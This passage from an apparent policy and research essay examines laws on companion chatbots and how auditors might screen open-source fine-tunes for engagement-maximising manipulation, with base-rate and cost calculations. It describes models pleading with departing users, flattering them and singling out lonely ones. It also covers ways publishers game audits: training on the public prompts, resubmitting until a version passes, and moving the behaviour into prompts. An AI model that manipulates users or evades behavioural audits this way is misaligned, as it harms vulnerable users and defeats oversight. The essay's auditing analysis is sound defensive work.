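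An operator can easily build an off switch for streaks, but clinginess learned in training is harder to turn off. If the companion's personality is in a separate adapter, the operator can stop loading it and use the base model. If the adapter has been merged into the weights, the operator needs either a second model or an instruction telling the merged model to be less clingy, which it may not follow reliably.

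Critics disagree about whether an off switch does too little or too much. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), of the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that it leaves users to protect themselves from designs that companies have carefully tested on them. She also worries that companies might use the off switch as a defence when a feature is manipulative enough to be illegal. The Commission considered requiring companies to switch addictive features off by default, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt businesses and the consumer experience. Among respondents to its consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred an opt-in.

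The technology industry objects that the rules duplicate existing law, as the title of CCIA's *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (2026) indicates. There is some overlap, but less for companion apps than for social networks, because many companion apps fall outside the Digital Services Act's rule on platforms.

Barhebréus writes in *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny* that the Commission was stricter with TikTok, suggesting that the company redesign its core features instead of relying on optional controls. Redesign seems the better approach for companions too, because a user who has become attached to a character may be the least likely to look for a setting that makes it colder.

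The Digital Fairness Act is still a proposal. When the Commission published it, the European Parliament and member states had yet to take positions. The act would not apply until 12 months after entering into force.

### Listed features: American state laws

Several American states have already passed laws on companion chatbots. The table compares four of them.

| Law | Duty most relevant to engagement | Takes effect |
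|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | Remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human | November 2025 |
| California SB 243 | Remind known minors every three hours to take a break | January 2026 |
| Washington HB 2225 | Take reasonable measures against manipulative engagement techniques aimed at minors | January 2027 |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Prevent chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors | January 2027 |

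Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) points out that Washington and Oregon limit engagement techniques more strictly than California does. An earlier version of California's bill would have stopped chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, but legislators removed that rule before passing the bill.

Washington's law comes closest to listing behaviours that an auditor might test. The Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 2225* defines manipulative engagement techniques as those that cause a companion to "engage in or prolong an emotional relationship" with the user. According to the National Law Review, examples include prompting a child to come back for emotional support and giving excessive praise. IAPP's *A view from DC* also lists building romantic bonds and asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going.

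A claimant in Washington would have to show that the operator knew the user was a minor, or aimed the chatbot at minors, and failed to take reasonable measures. They wouldn't have to prove that the child became addicted, or why the developer trained the model as it did. Chat logs could show the chatbot's behaviour, and test results could show whether the operator had checked for it. An operator that ran a differential test before launch and replaced a clingy fine-tune would have a much better defence than one that never tested the model. But the law gives little help to a lonely adult, or to a child whose age the operator doesn't know.

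Washington's definition also leaves out some gaming bots, general virtual assistants and narrow educational tools, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*. The same role-play fine-tune could therefore fall under the law in a companion app but not in a video game. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* reports that both states had trouble distinguishing companion chatbots from customer-service bots.

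Individuals can sue under the Californian, Washington and Oregon laws (FPF, *The Rest of the West*). In Oregon they can claim $1,000 per violation (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026). If a court counted every prohibited message as a separate violation, 50 such messages to one teenager could cost an operator $50,000.

Some critics think legislators are targeting the wrong problems. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbots. Ambrose warns against promoting an "addiction" narrative or making sycophancy a scapegoat, and prefers parental controls and narrow safeguards. She is right that the evidence for widespread addiction is weak, but the arguments against flattering advice and against letting a companion chatbot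 tell a child it will suffer without them don't depend on that evidence.

### Defective products and unfair practices

Older laws can also apply to chatbots. In American product-liability cases, a claimant typically argues that a product's defective design caused an injury. In the best-known chatbot case, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its chats.

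At that stage the court had to assume Garcia's allegations were true, so its ruling didn't establish that the app was defective. The companies agreed to settle in early 2026, before trial. At trial, her lawyers would have needed evidence linking particular design choices to her son's death, such as chat logs, internal documents and expert testimony. A behavioural audit could help show that a companion repeatedly behaved in a harmful way, but not that this behaviour had caused a particular death.

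The judge also let a claim proceed against Google as a component supplier, because Garcia alleged that Google had taken a substantial part in building its technology into the app. This part of the ruling is probably the most relevant to people who publish fine-tunes. Someone who trains a companion to a company's specification and helps to install it could face a similar claim. A hobbyist who uploads an adapter and has no contact with the company that uses it is in a much stronger position, though a claimant could still argue that the adapter itself was defective.

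In lawsuits against social networks, whether a claim goes ahead can depend on the particular feature. In 2023 a federal judge in California allowed claims that the platforms lacked tools for users to limit their own time, but not claims that they lacked default limits on session length. The judge relied partly on Section 230, a law that protects websites from liability for publishing other people's content. That protection is less certain for a chatbot, because the operator's own system generates the replies.

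The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection regulator, can act against a business practice as unfair if it shows that the practice causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they check their companion chatbots for harm to children. The orders were part of a study and didn't accuse the companies of breaking the law. But a regulator can use such orders to get evidence that outside auditors can't, such as records of a reward model that favours longer chats.

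The EU's new product-liability directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which would protect most hobbyists. A company that builds such software into its own product is still liable for that software's defects.

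### One companion model in four hands

In a hypothetical case, a student in Berlin trains a companion adapter for Qwen3-8B on replies chosen using an engagement reward model, and publishes it for free on Hugging Face. A company in Dublin builds a subscription app on it. A man in Seattle downloads the same adapter and chats with it at home.

The student deliberately chose training data that would increase engagement, but few of the rules apply to her. EU consumer law doesn't cover her because she isn't a trader, and the American companion laws don't cover her because she doesn't operate a service. The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models probably don't apply either. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies such a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and a small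 adapter takes a tiny fraction of that. Her legal position would change if she sold the model, worked for the Dublin company or hosted a public chat page.

Hugging Face is responsible mainly for responding to complaints. Under the Digital Services Act, a host must let people report illegal content, and it can become liable if it knows about such content and leaves it up. The host has no general duty to search for illegal content. Since no law clearly forbids the student from publishing her adapter, someone who complains that it is too clingy may not be reporting anything illegal. The Act's ban on manipulative interfaces covers the design of Hugging Face's own site, not the behaviour of the models people upload.

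A hub can set stricter rules than the law does. Hugging Face's content policy restricts malware, harassment and intentionally deceptive content, among other things, but a companion trained for long conversations doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. Alibaba released the base model, Qwen3-8B, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that places no limits on how a fine-tune treats its users.

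Most of the duties fall on the Dublin company, which is subject to the AI Act's ban on manipulation, existing consumer law and the new liability directive. If it has users in California, New York, Washington or Oregon, it must also follow those states' companion laws once they take effect. The KIDS Act and Digital Fairness Act would add further duties. The company can't avoid these duties by saying that a stranger trained the model. It would also struggle to recover damages from the student, because open-source licences usually disclaim liability. It therefore has good reason to test the adapter before launch.

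The man in Seattle has more control over the model than the app's customers do, since he can change its prompt or stop loading the adapter, but he has the least legal protection. The AI Act's duties for people who deploy AI don't apply to purely personal use, and Washington's law applies to operators, which his setup doesn't have. Nobody has to remind him that the companion isn't human or respond if he mentions suicide. If his 13-year-old daughter starts using it, there is still no company to which the rules for minors would apply.

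### Whether publishers should have duties

The best argument for regulating publishers is that they can prevent a problem before it spreads. One adapter may end up in dozens of apps and on thousands of home computers, and rules for operators don't cover the home users. Publishers also know things that are hard or impossible for others to find out. An auditor might spend weeks on the Berlin student's model without learning how she chose her examples, which she could explain in one sentence.

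A publisher can't control what happens to a model after release. Someone can make a harmless romance model manipulative by adding a new system prompt, and someone else may merge it into another model without the original publisher's knowledge. If hobbyists were liable for every later use, many would stop publishing or publish anonymously. Researchers would face the same risk for releasing models like the flattering and emotionally bonding ones in AuditBench, which exist so that others can practise detecting them.

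A ban on models that express affection could also restrict freedom of expression, because a fine-tune trained on romantic fiction is partly a creative work, and the ban would cover many stories that adults want to read. American courts haven't settled how far the law protects a model's output as speech. The judge in the Garcia case declined to hold, at that early stage, that it was protected. This problem would be greater for rules about the behaviour of published weights than for rules about how a company treats its customers.

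A duty to disclose would avoid most of these difficulties. Publishers would state whether they had used engagement data, an engagement reward model or tests of conversation length to train the model or choose between versions. They could still publish the model, and they wouldn't have to predict how strangers might use it. The student would have to add one line to her model card. A researcher who deliberately trained a model to be clingy could disclose that too, which would help anyone considering using it in an app.

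Dishonest publishers would lie or leave the line blank, and some honest ones wouldn't know how the models they had merged were trained, so "unknown" would have to be an acceptable answer. Even so, a company that built a companion app on a model marked "selected for longer conversations" could hardly claim it had no reason to test for clinginess. Hugging Face could add the question to its upload form without waiting for legislation.

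## Screening thousands of community releases: a worked example

A question on an upload form helps only when publishers answer it honestly. To find engagement-maximising fine-tunes that publishers don't disclose, a hub, regulator or research group would have to test releases in bulk, and most of the models it flagged could be false alarms. The share of false alarms depends partly on how common these fine-tunes are.

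### How many releases there are and how people use them

The number of public models on Hugging Face rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, according to a Chinese business-news report, 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. Many of these models are built for tasks other than chat, such as generating images or sorting text into categories.

Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family in August, with 180 to 210 more appearing each day, according to figures quoted by Constellation Research. By the end of November, Hugging Face's count had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* reports that Alibaba claims more than 300,000.

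Some derivatives are compressed copies of a model rather than fine-tunes. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and reports 191,072 declared links between a fine-tune and its parent. One IBM model had 18 direct descendants, of which 13 were compressed copies and five were fine-tunes.

Few of these models attract much use. 华尔街见闻 reports that by mid-2026, 85.6% of models on the hub had been downloaded fewer than 200 times, while 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads.

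The best usage figures come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. In *State of AI* (2026), a study of its traffic, role-play made up more than half of the tokens that open models processed. That may no longer hold, because *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which uses OpenRouter data up to October 2026, puts programming at half of classified tokens across open and closed models combined. Open models still lean towards both programming and role-play, according to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026). Longpre and colleagues warn that OpenRouter has a limited range of models and users. Its data also leaves out anyone running a model at home.

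Token counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model, since one devoted role-player can use as many tokens as hundreds of casual users. In a survey before their trial, Kirk and colleagues found that 33% of their British participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most of these people used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and only 5% used a dedicated companion. In a Reddit community for people with AI partners, *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) found that 1.3% used local or open-source models. The true share could be higher, because users of a companion app may not know that it runs on an open model.

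Nobody seems to have measured how many community releases target engagement. We can't infer the number from usage figures, because a role-play model may have been trained only to write good fiction.

### One test on 10,000 releases

The rates in this example are assumptions. An auditor tests 10,000 community fine-tunes, of which 1%, or 100, were deliberately trained to maximise engagement. A prompt test correctly flags 80% of these 100 models and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900. This produces 80 correct flags and 495 false alarms, so only about 14% of the 575 flags are correct.

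In general,

Share of flags that are right = (p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of releases that are targets, c is the share of targets the test catches and f is the share of other models it wrongly flags. The result depends heavily on p, the number nobody knows.

| Assumed share of targets | Targets caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |
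| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |

The auditor can't work out the number of targets from the number of flags alone. If the test wrongly flagged 5.75% of ordinary models instead of 5%, a hub with no targets would produce the same 575 flags. To measure the false-alarm rate to within one percentage point, the auditor would need about 1,800 fine-tunes known not to be targets, and no such collection seems to exist.

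Some of the 495 models wrongly flagged as built to maximise engagement may still plead with departing users because of careless training, and an app developer would want to know about the pleading. The auditor could justifiably publish "this model often pleads with users who say goodbye" about any model it has confirmed does this. Publishing "this model was built to keep you talking" on the same evidence would wrongly accuse about six publishers for every one correctly identified.

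### Adding a second test

The auditor now puts the 575 flagged models through a conversation test, which catches 90% of targets and wrongly flags 5% of other models. If the two tests' errors are independent, the conversation test flags 72 of the 80 targets and about 25 of the 495 other models, so about 74% of the remaining flags are correct. It also misses eight targets, in addition to the 20 that the prompt test missed.

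Assuming that the two tests make independent errors is optimistic, because both might use a judge that mistakes affection for manipulation, or include romantic characters that any judge would find clingy. The table shows what happens if the conversation test repeats more of the prompt test's false alarms but still keeps 72 targets.

| Share of false alarms repeated | False alarms left | Flags that are right |
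|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 25 | 74% |
| 20% | 99 | 42% |
| 50% | 248 | 23% |
| 100% | 495 | 13% |

If the conversation test also caught every target that the prompt test had caught, all 80 would remain, 14% of flags would be right, and the auditor would have learned nothing from the extra test.

Two tests can wrongly flag the same models even when they share no judge or prompts. Imagine that 1,980 of the 9,900 ordinary models are built for role-play, and that each test wrongly flags 20% of these but only 1.25% of the rest. Each test's overall false-alarm rate is still 5%. But the prompt test wrongly flags 396 role-play models, and the conversation test flags 20% of those again. Both tests therefore wrongly flag about 80 models instead of 25, and fewer than half of the remaining flags are correct. An auditor should measure error rates separately for role-play models, which are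 also the most likely to attract attention.

### Behaviour that rarely appears

The 80% catch rate assumes that most targets misbehave often enough for a prompt test to notice. A model that shows a behaviour in only 2% of contexts can easily escape. If the tester draws prompts at random from those contexts, the chance of seeing nothing in n prompts is 0.98ⁿ. With 100 prompts, this is 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13, so the tester misses the behaviour 13% of the time. To cut that to 1%, the tester needs

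n = ln(0.01) / ln(0.98) ≈ 228 prompts

If the behaviour appears in only half of the replies in the right context, the overall rate is 1% and the tester needs 459 replies. At an overall rate of 0.1%, the tester needs about 4,600.

More prompts also create more chances for the judge to make a mistake. If the judge wrongly marks just 0.5% of ordinary replies as manipulative, a model that gives 228 ordinary replies will get at least one false mark 68% of the time (1 − 0.995²²⁸). A single bad reply should therefore lead to a closer look instead of a flag. If the reply pleaded with a lonely user not to leave, the tester could write 50 variations on that situation and run them on both the fine-tune and its base model. If the behaviour is real, it should reappear in many of the variations.

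Choosing contexts likely to trigger the behaviour helps much more than adding random prompts. If half of the tester's prompts fall in the situation that triggers it, seven prompts bring the risk of missing it below 1% (0.5⁷ ≈ 0.8%), but the tester has to guess the situation. The figure of 228 assumes that the prompts resemble real use, and a test set with no lonely users could miss the behaviour however large it was.

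### A staged procedure

It makes sense to run cheap checks on every model and save expensive ones for those that still look suspicious. The costs below are rough and exclude the salaries of the people who build and run the system.

**Card, data and lineage.** The auditor first checks what the publisher says about the release and which model it came from. Spending five minutes on each of 10,000 releases would take one person 833 hours. At the $25 an hour that Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators to document models, this would cost about $21,000. A language model could do a first pass for much less.

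This is the only stage likely to produce direct evidence of purpose, such as a stated aim, an engagement reward in the training code or a link to a contest like Chaiverse. Often there will be little to read. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1,922,385 Hugging Face models and found that the metadata listed a base model for 29.6% of them and training datasets for 7.1%. Some models had no base to list because their makers trained them from scratch. Laufer and colleagues found that 67% of models had a card, but a derivative's card was on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derivatives' cards contained wording indicating that they were generated automatically.

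Missing entries also make it hard to reconstruct a model's family tree from metadata alone. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) calls the resulting errors "lineage mirages", which obscure a model's true history.

The weights can help identify a release's base model. An auditor can rule out most candidates because their matrices have the wrong dimensions, then subtract each remaining candidate's weights from the release's. If the publisher merged a rank-8 adapter into the base, subtracting the true base leaves W − W₀ = BA in each altered matrix, so every row of the difference is a combination of the same eight rows. Subtracting an unrelated model would leave no such pattern. Compression obscures the pattern because rounding changes every weight slightly, and a fine-tune that adjusted all the weights may not show it. In either case,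 the true base should still usually be much closer to the release than unrelated models are.

**Differential test.** The auditor next runs the prompt test on each release and its verified base. If the test uses 660 prompts and takes ten minutes on a processor that rents for $2 an hour, and the judge costs $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, the total is about 90 cents a release, or $9,000 for all 10,000. This assumes the judge reads 600 tokens and writes 50 for each reply. Larger models would cost more. The auditor can test a popular base once and reuse the results for its fine-tunes if the system prompt and settings are the same.

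A large difference makes inheritance unlikely but leaves the publisher's purpose open.

**Long simulated conversations.** The 575 flagged releases then go to the conversation test, in which an investigator agent plays different kinds of user. The audits by Sheshadri and colleagues with Claude Haiku 4.5 used 16 runs per model, each of 25,000 tokens. At $5 per million output tokens, the price 龙 gives in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, that is about 13 cents a run, $2 a release and $1,150 for all 575. Running the suspect models would add to this, as would the agent's input tokens, whose cost could be considerable because the agent rereads the conversation at every turn.

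The assumed 90% catch rate may be realistic for open affection but is far too high for subtler behaviour such as deference, which ordinary questioning usually missed in AuditBench. People should also read the transcripts before anyone accuses a publisher. Spending an hour reading those for each of the 97 remaining releases would cost about $2,400.

If a model pleads only with lonely users, that is better evidence of the kind of reward used in training than of a plan to single them out. Models trained on simulated users' approval learned such targeting without being designed to.

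**Weights and internal activity.** The auditor can compare the 97 releases' internal activity with the base model's or use limited-parameter fine-tuning. In their AuditBench experiments, Kane and colleagues tried seven settings for the share of weights allowed to change and trained five times at each, for a total of 35 short runs per model. If each run took ten minutes at $2 an hour, that would cost about $12 a release, or $1,100 for all 97. Fewer settings would probably be enough, but nobody has tested the method in a realistic audit.

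These checks could strengthen a case based on a suspicious dataset, but they can't recover the rule the publisher used to choose examples.

**Human trials.** A four-week trial as large as the one by Kirk and colleagues would take 3,380 to 6,760 hours of participants' time. At an assumed $15 an hour, their pay alone would be $51,000 to $101,000, more than the roughly $35,000 estimated for all the earlier stages. Only a model that reaches very many people could justify this expense. A trial would show whether the model harms its users, which matters more to them than why someone built it, but it would provide no further evidence of the developer's intent.

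| Stage | Releases examined | Estimated cost | What it adds on intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card, data and lineage | 10,000 | $21,000 | Sometimes a stated aim or a known reward |
| Differential test | 10,000 | $9,000 | Makes inheritance from the base unlikely |
| Long conversations and human reading | 575 | At least $3,600 | Shows when the behaviour appears and with whom |
| Weights and internal activity | 97 | $1,100 | May indicate the subject of the training data |
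| Human trial | One widely used model | $51,000 or more | Nothing |

The auditor should also run the conversation test on a few hundred unflagged releases. Under the assumed rates, only 20 of the 9,425 unflagged releases are targets, so a sample of 300 would usually contain one or none. Finding five would show that the prompt test misses far more targets than the auditor thought.

### Popular models or a random sample

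An auditor who can't afford to test everything could start with the most downloaded releases. If the 10,000 releases followed the hub-wide pattern, the top 150 would account for about 99% of downloads. Testing those would protect the most people per dollar. But if the 100 targets were equally common at every level of popularity, only one or two of them would be in the top 150.

Downloads are also an imperfect guide to use. Longpre and colleagues count at most one download per user per day, so a company that downloads a companion model once and serves it to 100,000 customers counts the same as a hobbyist. Automated software can inflate the figures for other models. The most downloaded model in Friedman's July 2026 snapshot (*Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*) was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, with 255.4 million downloads. It converts sentences into numbers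 for tasks such as search and can't hold a conversation. An auditor should therefore rank only chat models, and move a release up the list if a known app uses it or other publishers have merged it into their own models.

Screening speed also matters because interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face (2026). Between 180 and 210 new Qwen derivatives appear each day, or roughly 8,000 in six weeks. A yearly audit of the most popular releases would mostly examine models that people had already lost interest in.

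A random sample protects fewer people directly, but it is the only one of the two that can estimate how common targets are. If an auditor thoroughly examined 300 randomly chosen releases and found no targets, they could be about 95% confident that the true share was below 1% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This assumes that the auditor would recognise a target, which is doubtful when the publisher has revealed nothing about the training. The same sample could give a more reliable estimate of how many releases generate pleas to stay when users try to leave, because identifying such pleas requires no judgement about purpose.

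With a limited budget, the best plan is probably to test chat models as soon as their downloads start to climb and to set aside enough money to test a few hundred randomly chosen releases each year. The random sample should come first if the aim is to decide whether the problem deserves a larger programme.

### How publishers may respond

Once a test is public, some publishers will use it to improve their models. A publisher who learns that its companion model pleads with users who try to leave may remove the examples of pleading from the training data and retrain the model.

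Other developers will try to pass the screen without changing their models much. If they train a model on the published prompts, it can learn to behave well only on those. To detect this, auditors can keep some prompts private and replace them regularly. A model that does much better on the public prompts than on equally difficult private ones has probably been trained on the public ones.

A simpler problem is that publishers can keep submitting new versions until one passes. If a test misses each version of a clingy model 20% of the time, and the misses are independent, a publisher who submits ten versions has an 89% chance that at least one will pass (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Chaiverse developers climbed the leaderboard in much the same way. Auditors could limit how often a publisher can request a test, and retest any release that passes after several failures.

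A publisher could also put the engagement-seeking in a recommended prompt or reply selector instead of the weights, so the auditor would have to test the model together with those components.

Honest publishers can't challenge a result if auditors keep the whole test secret. Auditors could publish the method and error rates, keep the current prompts private, and show each publisher the transcripts that led to a flag.

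Publishers' most damaging response may be to stop disclosing their use of engagement data. They will do this if disclosure brings a warning label or an immediate audit, and the auditor will then lose the most direct and easily obtained evidence of purpose. A hub could reduce this risk by treating disclosure as routine and basing any warning on how the model behaves.
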